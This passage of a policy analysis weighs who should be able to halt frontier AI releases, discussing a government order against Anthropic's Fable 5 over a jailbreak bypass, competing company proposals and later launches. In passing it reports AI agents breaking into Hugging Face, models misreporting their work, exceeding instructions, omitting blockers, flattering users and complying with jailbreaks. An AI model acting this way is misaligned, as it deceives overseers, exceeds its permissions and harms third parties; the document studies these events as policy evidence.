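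| FTC order | Unfair or deceptive practice | FTC or federal judge | Settlement or hearing | United States | Federal courts | Facial recognition, but no frontier model |
| Chinese suspension | Serious breach or refusal to correct one | Internet regulator or another agency | Usually a chance to correct first | China | Administrative review or courts | Small services, reportedly |
| South Korean order | Breach of the AI Basic Act | Science ministry | Investigation first | South Korea | Administrative courts | None known |
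| UK privacy notice | Misuse of personal data | Privacy regulator | Usually a preliminary notice | United Kingdom | Tribunal | Threatened against Snap |

On these facts, officials would struggle to justify removing the model under any power in the table. The Commission could ask for the tester's report and the developer's own results, and could begin an evaluation if the answers were poor. An interim measure would almost certainly fail, because minor flaws that other models can find don't create an urgent risk of serious damage. The privacy regulators would have no personal data to protect. California and the FTC could look for false advertising, but would have no reason to ask a judge to shut the model down that weekend. Chinese and South Korean officials might order a correction if the bypass broke one of their rules.

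If further tests show that the same technique works on power-grid software and the developer refuses to act, the Commission could then argue that the developer had broken its duty to reduce systemic risk. It could order the developer to stop supplying the model in Europe during the investigation. California could seek an emergency order on a nuisance theory, though it would have to persuade a judge that the danger was immediate.

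Commerce restricted Fable 5 a day after the Treasury secretary heard about Amazon's bypass. The Commission has never shown that it can act that quickly, and 36 evaluators would have to reproduce the bypass while the developer disputed its importance. To issue an urgent order, the Commission would also have to identify a rule that the developer appeared to have broken, which Commerce Secretary Lutnick did not have to do.

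## Who should be able to stop a release, and what the 2026 decisions set as precedent

An agency that must show that a developer broke a rule before it can act will usually be slower than the Commerce Department was in June, and a developer that no one can compel may not act at all. Few people in this debate want either officials or companies to have unlimited discretion. They disagree about who should make the final decision when a developer thinks a model is safe enough and the government does not.

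Critics of the June order also predicted its effects. Developers launched several strong models between July and December, so some of those predictions can be checked.

### The argument for leaving the decision to developers

1. A developer knows its model better than any outsider.
2. It can act faster than a government.
3. It can restrict access more precisely.
4. It has good reasons to be careful.
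5. So the developer should decide whether to release, restrict or withdraw a model.

A developer has the training records, the usage logs and the staff who built the model, whereas Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent learned about the Fable 5 bypass from another company's chief executive. But a company can still misread the information it has. An OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages in May, and the company was still running the tests when agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Officials may also know things a developer doesn't, such as which foreign agency is trying to get access. Outsiders can share what they know and leave the decision to the developer, but an agency could equally well decide after hearing from the developer.

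Speed is a better argument for leaving the decision to developers. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions two days after it released the flattering version of GPT-4o, and a company can disable an abusive account in minutes. But that speed doesn't help if the company decides there is nothing to fix. Anthropic kept Fable 5 running through hours of calls, and the government still issued its order the same day. Supporters of developer control can reply that officials acted that quickly only because they skipped the tests that would have shown how serious the bypass was. An agency that ran those tests might need days or weeks, and would depend on the developer to limit the damage in the meantime.

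A developer can also block one customer or one kind of request without cutting off everyone else. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick aimed the June order at foreign nationals, but Americans lost access to the models too because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart. He later let named organisations use Mythos 5 again, so officials can be precise when they know who the customers are. They will usually have to get that information from the developer.

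Finally, a developer that releases a dangerous model can lose customers and end up in court. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that these concerns can be enough to stop a release, but that model misreported its work and exceeded its instructions, which would have bothered paying customers. Market pressure is much weaker when a customer uses a model to attack someone who never bought it, such as a water company. Lawsuits can add some pressure in those cases, but the victim has to prove that the model caused the harm, and no company could pay for the damage in the worst cases.

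These are good reasons to let the developer act first in an emergency and carry out any restriction, but much weaker reasons to say that nobody should be able to overrule a developer that does nothing.

### The argument for a public power

1. A developer bears only part of the harm its model can do.
2. It competes with other developers, which pushes it to release early.
3. It judges its own case.
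4. It can change its own rules.
5. So a public body should be able to stop a release.

A company's decision to launch a model can depend on how much of the damage it would pay for. Suppose a hypothetical launch would earn a company $200 million and carries a 1% chance of an attack that does $50 billion in damage. The expected damage is $500 million, more than the launch would earn. But if the company would pay for only a tenth of the damage, its own expected cost is $50 million, so it launches.

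The objection is that a developer doesn't receive all the benefits either. If customers gain $400 million more from the model than they pay for it, the total benefit is $600 million and the launch is worthwhile after all. An official who gets blamed for attacks but no credit for useful products would block it. The best reply is that a model delayed by mistake can still come out next month, but nobody can undo a successful attack on a hospital. This reply supports a temporary stop with a deadline much more strongly than an open-ended veto.

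Competition has already affected developers' safety policies. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause partly because rivals might carry on, and OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model. A public body could apply the same limit to every American developer, but not to Moonshot AI in China, whose open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on simulated attacks. However, open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones in hacking by several months, so American developers could all wait a few weeks without losing that lead. A year-long delay would be much harder to defend.

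Anthropic had a financial conflict of interest when it rated the Fable 5 bypass as minor. Officials can have conflicts too, and the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic when it issued the order. EFF, a digital-rights group, argues that the government has repeatedly singled the company out, and notes that a court issued a preliminary injunction against earlier sanctions on it. Giving officials the decision would therefore still leave it with an interested party, unless an independent tester or a court also had a say.

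Companies have rewritten their safety policies when a model came close to the limits, but governments also change course, as the Trump administration did within ten days of disclaiming any licensing requirement. A statute would be harder to change than a company policy or an executive order. Companies' record of rewriting their policies is therefore an argument for legislation, and gives little support to case-by-case decisions by the executive branch.

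Another difficulty is that a government's power to stop a release can affect people in other countries, to whom that government doesn't answer. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes a presidential memorandum on AI and national security, issued a week before the order, in which Trump told agencies to make sure that no company could disable, without the government's approval, an AI system American forces depend on. His administration then made Anthropic cut off allied governments that were using its models to find flaws in critical systems. Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister, wrote that a country relying on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". An American agency with better procedures would be fairer to Anthropic, but French users still couldn't vote out the people in charge of it.

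### Anthropic's proposal for a power to block

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a government power to stop releases two days before the government used such a power against his company. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) compares frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before carrying passengers. He wants qualified outsiders to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. If a model failed, the government could block or reverse its release.

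Anthropic previously focused on transparency laws. Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have created paperwork without addressing the real dangers. He now thinks the dangers are clear enough for binding rules, and that stricter ones may be necessary if AI becomes more like nuclear material than like aircraft.

Anthropic (2026) published the details in its Advanced AI Framework. The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. An agency could act in four situations:

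- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or independent evaluation.
- The evaluator was not qualified or sufficiently disinterested.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the outside one found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards running.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Anthropic offers several optional protections against misuse of this power. Officials might have to sue for any remedy, though in an imminent catastrophe they could take temporary measures that lapse unless a court upholds them. They might be allowed to act only on the four listed grounds, not on their own assessment of the risk. They might also have to treat equally capable models alike, and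 a developer that objects could get fast court review.

With all of these protections, the June order would almost certainly have failed. Amazon, which found the bypass, is a major investor in Anthropic, and under the framework an evaluator should have no financial interest in the developer. Officials would have needed a qualified evaluator to confirm a catastrophic risk, and would then have had to persuade a judge.

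The same protections could delay the response to an emergency. Suppose an evaluator approves a model in March and a criminal group finds a universal jailbreak in April. If officials can't act on their own assessment, they have to wait for a new evaluation, even if an intelligence agency is watching the group use the jailbreak. A short emergency order based on the agency's evidence, followed by a court hearing, would work better. Anthropic's options include the temporary order and the hearing, but Congress would have to leave out or loosen the limit on officials acting on their own assessments.

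Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, did so, comparing Amodei's plan to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that no generic drugs reach the market. The revenue and spending thresholds partly answer this criticism because they exempt small companies, but they don't help a large developer that wants to publish weights. That developer would have to pass the tests, and an evaluator would have good reason to be stricter with it because nobody could reverse the release.

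### OpenAI's proposal for tests without a veto

On June 2, the day of Trump's executive order, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a plan that would require the most capable models to be evaluated before release by CAISI, the government's testing centre. CAISI would recommend safeguards, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and explain how it had responded.

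OpenAI would guard against arbitrary use mainly with a deadline set by law. If CAISI ran out of time, staff or computing power, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI also wants the requirement to cover only the most capable systems and to let developers share a model with other testers during the review.

This would have improved the GPT-5.6 launch, which OpenAI limited at officials' request 24 days later. The public would have learned what the testers found, and OpenAI would have had a date after which it could go ahead. It would not have helped in a case like Fable 5's, where the developer had heard the concern and disagreed. CAISI could only have published its disagreement, which might embarrass a company into changing its mind but wouldn't stop one that thought it was right.

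OpenAI writes that private companies acting alone should not decide how society manages these risks, but it leaves release decisions to them. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests a mixture of real concern and business interest, because compulsory tests favour large companies and could shut cheap Chinese open-weight models out of the American market.

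OpenAI moved closer to a binding limit after the Hugging Face break-in. Chris Lehane (2026), its head of global affairs, writes on the company's behalf in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that governments should set shared safety standards for when development must slow or stop. He concedes that the leading laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing these risks. He does not say who would enforce a shared standard against a company that claimed to meet it, a question the June plan had settled in the developer's favour.

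### Critics of executive power, open models and resilience

Some of the strongest objections to the June order came from organisations that usually favour light regulation. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls need physical checkpoints. An inspector can match a machine's serial number to a licence and visit the warehouse, but people use a hosted model through accounts, which leaves nothing physical to inspect. Users can hide their location, and nothing in the order stopped an American from passing Fable 5's answers to a foreigner.

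This is a good argument against using export controls on a mass-market chatbot, but it is less persuasive for Mythos 5, because Anthropic already decides which organisations get access and can demand identity documents. More broadly, R Street wants predictable, durable rules that apply to every company, and warns that the order has become a "standing policy tool" for this president and later ones.

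The libertarian Cato Institute thinks the government's order fell short of four principles: people should be able to know the rules, know them in advance, rely on officials to stay within their legal authority, and expect similar cases to get similar treatment. It argues, for example, that if advanced hacking ability was the reason for the order, other laboratories should have received letters too. Cato also quotes Anthropic, which objected to how officials had used the power but accepted that they should have it. On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

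The left-leaning Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts, and possibly a way for Congress to override the decision. It describes the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, both bills, as early attempts to deal with parts of the problem.

Developers of open-weight models worry instead that any government control has to come before publication, because a power to withdraw means little once the weights are public. Moonshot sets its own limit on the hacking ability of the models it publishes, which is easy to follow and gives nobody outside the company a say. OpenAI also signed an open letter in favour of open weights. Lehane argues on its behalf that most open models compete on cost and control, and that safety rules should not become "open-weights policy by another name". Lehane's description fits most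 open models, but it fits K3.1 Pro poorly.

In the United States, developers of open models have also struggled to find out what the rules are. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish its voluntary review framework. They argued that keeping it secret favours the large companies that have seen it. Publishing it would do the government little harm, since the test threshold could stay classified.

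In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) put less weight on controlling releases. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that work no matter who has the models. They call this resilience, and write that it is the most neglected defence and "must become central". In cybersecurity, it would mean repairing old software and helping hospitals and water companies recover from attacks.

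The Glasswing results partly support them, because early access did little for open-source projects without the staff to make repairs. But repairs also take time, which a delayed release can provide. Anthropic and OpenAI both include long sections on resilience in their plans, so they do not treat it as an alternative to government testing. The disagreement is about where to spend money and political effort, and on current evidence another thousand paid repairs would help open-source software more than another month of delay.

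| Proposal | Who could stop a release | Protection against arbitrary use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | An agency, possibly only through a court | Listed grounds, equal treatment, fast court review |
| OpenAI, June | The developer, after a compulsory government test | No government veto, and a legal deadline for the test |
| Center for American Progress | The president, temporarily | Disclosure, court review, possible override by Congress |
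| R Street Institute | Not specified; opposes export controls on hosted models | Predictable rules that apply to everyone |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Not their main concern | Less reliance on stopping releases |

### What the 2026 decisions bind anyone to

None of the decisions created a legal precedent, because no court ruled on them. The government could issue another export-control letter, and the company that receives it could make the arguments that Anthropic never tested. But an official who wants to send one now has a letter to copy and knows that Anthropic shut down its models the same evening.

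The terms of Fable 5's return may matter more. Officials settled for a classifier that reliably blocked the known technique, and a developer in the same position could ask for the same deal. It could also expect officials to ask for promises like Anthropic's in return, including early access to new models.

OpenAI's two decisions set a weak precedent, and only for OpenAI. The company delayed Astra because it suspected the model was Critical, without waiting for proof, so it would look bad if it ignored a similar suspicion next time. Lehane cites the company's record when he promises that it will slow or stop work on systems it can't make safe enough.

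The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra was harder to turn into a rule, as its successor shows. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 50 days after confirming the cancellation. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests they were more likely to omit that something, such as a missing file, had blocked their work. OpenAI says it added instructions to its coding tool that greatly reduce these omissions.

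OpenAI said it dropped GPT-6.1 partly because the model reported its own actions less reliably than its predecessor. GPT-6.2 also did worse on some tests of honest reporting, and OpenAI released it. Its lapses may well have been milder, and failing to mention a missing file is less serious than lying about an unauthorised action. But the cancellation did not commit OpenAI to holding back every model that reports less honestly, and without a published pass mark, nobody outside the company can tell how much worse a model must get before OpenAI holds it back.

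### Has a narrow jailbreak become grounds for recall?

Anthropic objected in June that a "narrow potential jailbreak" should not justify recalling a product with so many users. If it did, companies could hardly release anything, since testers find some weakness in every model. R Street asked whether the government now had a kill switch it could use whenever a flaw surfaced. The newsletter article *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?* predicted that more unexplained orders would make companies "slow-walk new models".

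Developers kept releasing new models. Anthropic followed Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 and then, on November 9, Fable 5.2. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra in under five months. Google launched Gemini 4 Argon and, on October 28, its new flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon (Deutscher, 2026, *Google debuts flagship Gemini 4 Carbon model with cybersecurity upgrades*). No second takedown order is publicly known.

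In OpenAI's own launch tests, GPT-6 Astra still complied with some requests that used cybersecurity jailbreaks. Officials could read those results but are not known to have acted on them.

The critics could still be right, because they were describing what would happen if the government applied its June standard to everyone, and it hasn't. The order is better seen as an exception, shaped by Amazon's warning and a bad relationship with one company. That makes a general slowdown in releases less likely, but it also makes it less likely that similar cases will be treated alike. Developers still can't look up how serious a jailbreak has to be before the government acts.

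### Does punishing disclosure teach silence?

A company might reasonably conclude from 2026 that being honest about security problems will hurt it. Amazon reported a bypass to Anthropic, and within days Anthropic had lost two products. OpenAI published a long account of the Hugging Face break-in, and California later sued it over the attack.

So far, the large developers have kept publishing. OpenAI's technical report and Anthropic's October account of Claude's behaviour on real websites both came out after the June order. OpenAI also published the unflattering test results for GPT-6.2 the day after California sued, though it must have prepared most of that page earlier. The lawsuit is too recent to have visibly affected what companies disclose.

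An obvious weakness of this evidence is that it leaves out any incident a company successfully hid. Some disclosures came late, like the news of the Medicare breach, or from someone other than the company, like the report of the hijacked German website. California also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged far more incidents to investigators than it had published.

The incentives to disclose security findings also differ from case to case. Amazon reported the bypass, suffered no penalty and helped test the repair, so outside testers have little reason to keep quiet. A developer that finds a bypass itself has more to fear from telling officials. But California's unfair business practices claim gives developers a reason to disclose publicly, because it depends partly on a gap between what OpenAI told the public and what it knew. Publishing more would have narrowed that gap, even if it gave the state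 more incidents to cite in its nuisance claim.

A legal duty to report would make silence risky too. Lehane supports a duty to notify the victim promptly in writing when a model, during development or testing, gets past another organisation's security controls and materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential information. That would cover the Hugging Face attack and probably the Medicare breach, but not Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police, because submitting a form on a public website doesn't bypass any security.

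Anthropic's proposal would require companies to report critical incidents to the government within 15 days and would exempt those reports from public-records requests. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to report, but the public may not learn of an incident until a journalist uncovers it.

### Are restricted launches now the default?

Many of the most prominent launches since April began with a limited group, which made restricted release look like the new standard practice for models that are good at hacking. The autumn launches make that less clear.

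| Model | Launch | Who could use it at first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 7 | About 50 organisations, with no public version |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9 | Everyone |
| GPT-5.6 | June 26 | About 20 companies, for at least 12 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | Selected security organisations, with paying users due within days |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September 30 | Cybersecurity defenders |
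| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9 | Everyone |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17 | Paying ChatGPT users, education users and programmers |

Google's decision is the best new evidence for the claim, because Google staged a flagship launch only after Anthropic and OpenAI had done so. *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (Riley, 2026) reported the staged launch. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a trusted-access programme called Fairwind, so all three leading American developers now have one.

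But the two most recent launches in the table had no waiting period for ordinary customers. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in ChatGPT, its coding tool and its API at the same time (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). The model was an upgrade to one that OpenAI had rated Critical for hacking 11 weeks earlier. The first public model of Mythos's class came 63 days after Mythos Preview, while the wait was about 12 days for GPT-5.6 and a few days for GPT-6 Astra.

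The division between versions has lasted. As in June, Fable is open to everyone and organisations need approval to use Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Developers now seem to restrict access for the first week when a model is a big step up or the safeguards are new. For an upgrade, they appear to trust the safeguards they already have.

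That is sensible if the upgrade is small, but risky if a series of upgrades adds up to a large jump in ability that never gets its own cautious launch. OpenAI's June plan would partly address this by setting thresholds in advance for when a new version needs another evaluation.

### Do developers now consult officials first?

The answer depends on what counts as consulting. Developers were already informing the government before the June order. Anthropic's testing agreement dates from 2024, and in the Fable 5 launch announcement Anthropic said it was offering Mythos 5 "in collaboration with the US government". Neither the agreement nor the collaboration protected the company from the order, which came three days after the announcement.

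GPT-5.6 is still the clearest example of a developer waiting for government permission. OpenAI agreed to limit that launch, and Engadget subtitled its report "So much for voluntary review" (Washenko, 2026, *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers*). With GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, OpenAI informed the administration of its plans and is not known to have waited for approval.

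There is little evidence of whether officials were involved in the later launches. If Anthropic kept its June promise of early access and judged that the promise applied to Fable 5.2, officials saw the model before the public did. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all agreed to the voluntary review by then, and there was time for one before each launch. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented Google's approach to the public on October 13. Google's report on Argon has sections on independent safety testing and on work with other outside parties, but such testing can take place without officials having a say over the launch.

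Developers routinely tell officials about major models, and did so before the events of 2026. Because the reviews are secret, only the developers and the government know whether companies now also wait for an answer before release. If officials had asked OpenAI to delay GPT-6.2 Astra by a week and it had quietly agreed, the launch would have looked the same from outside.
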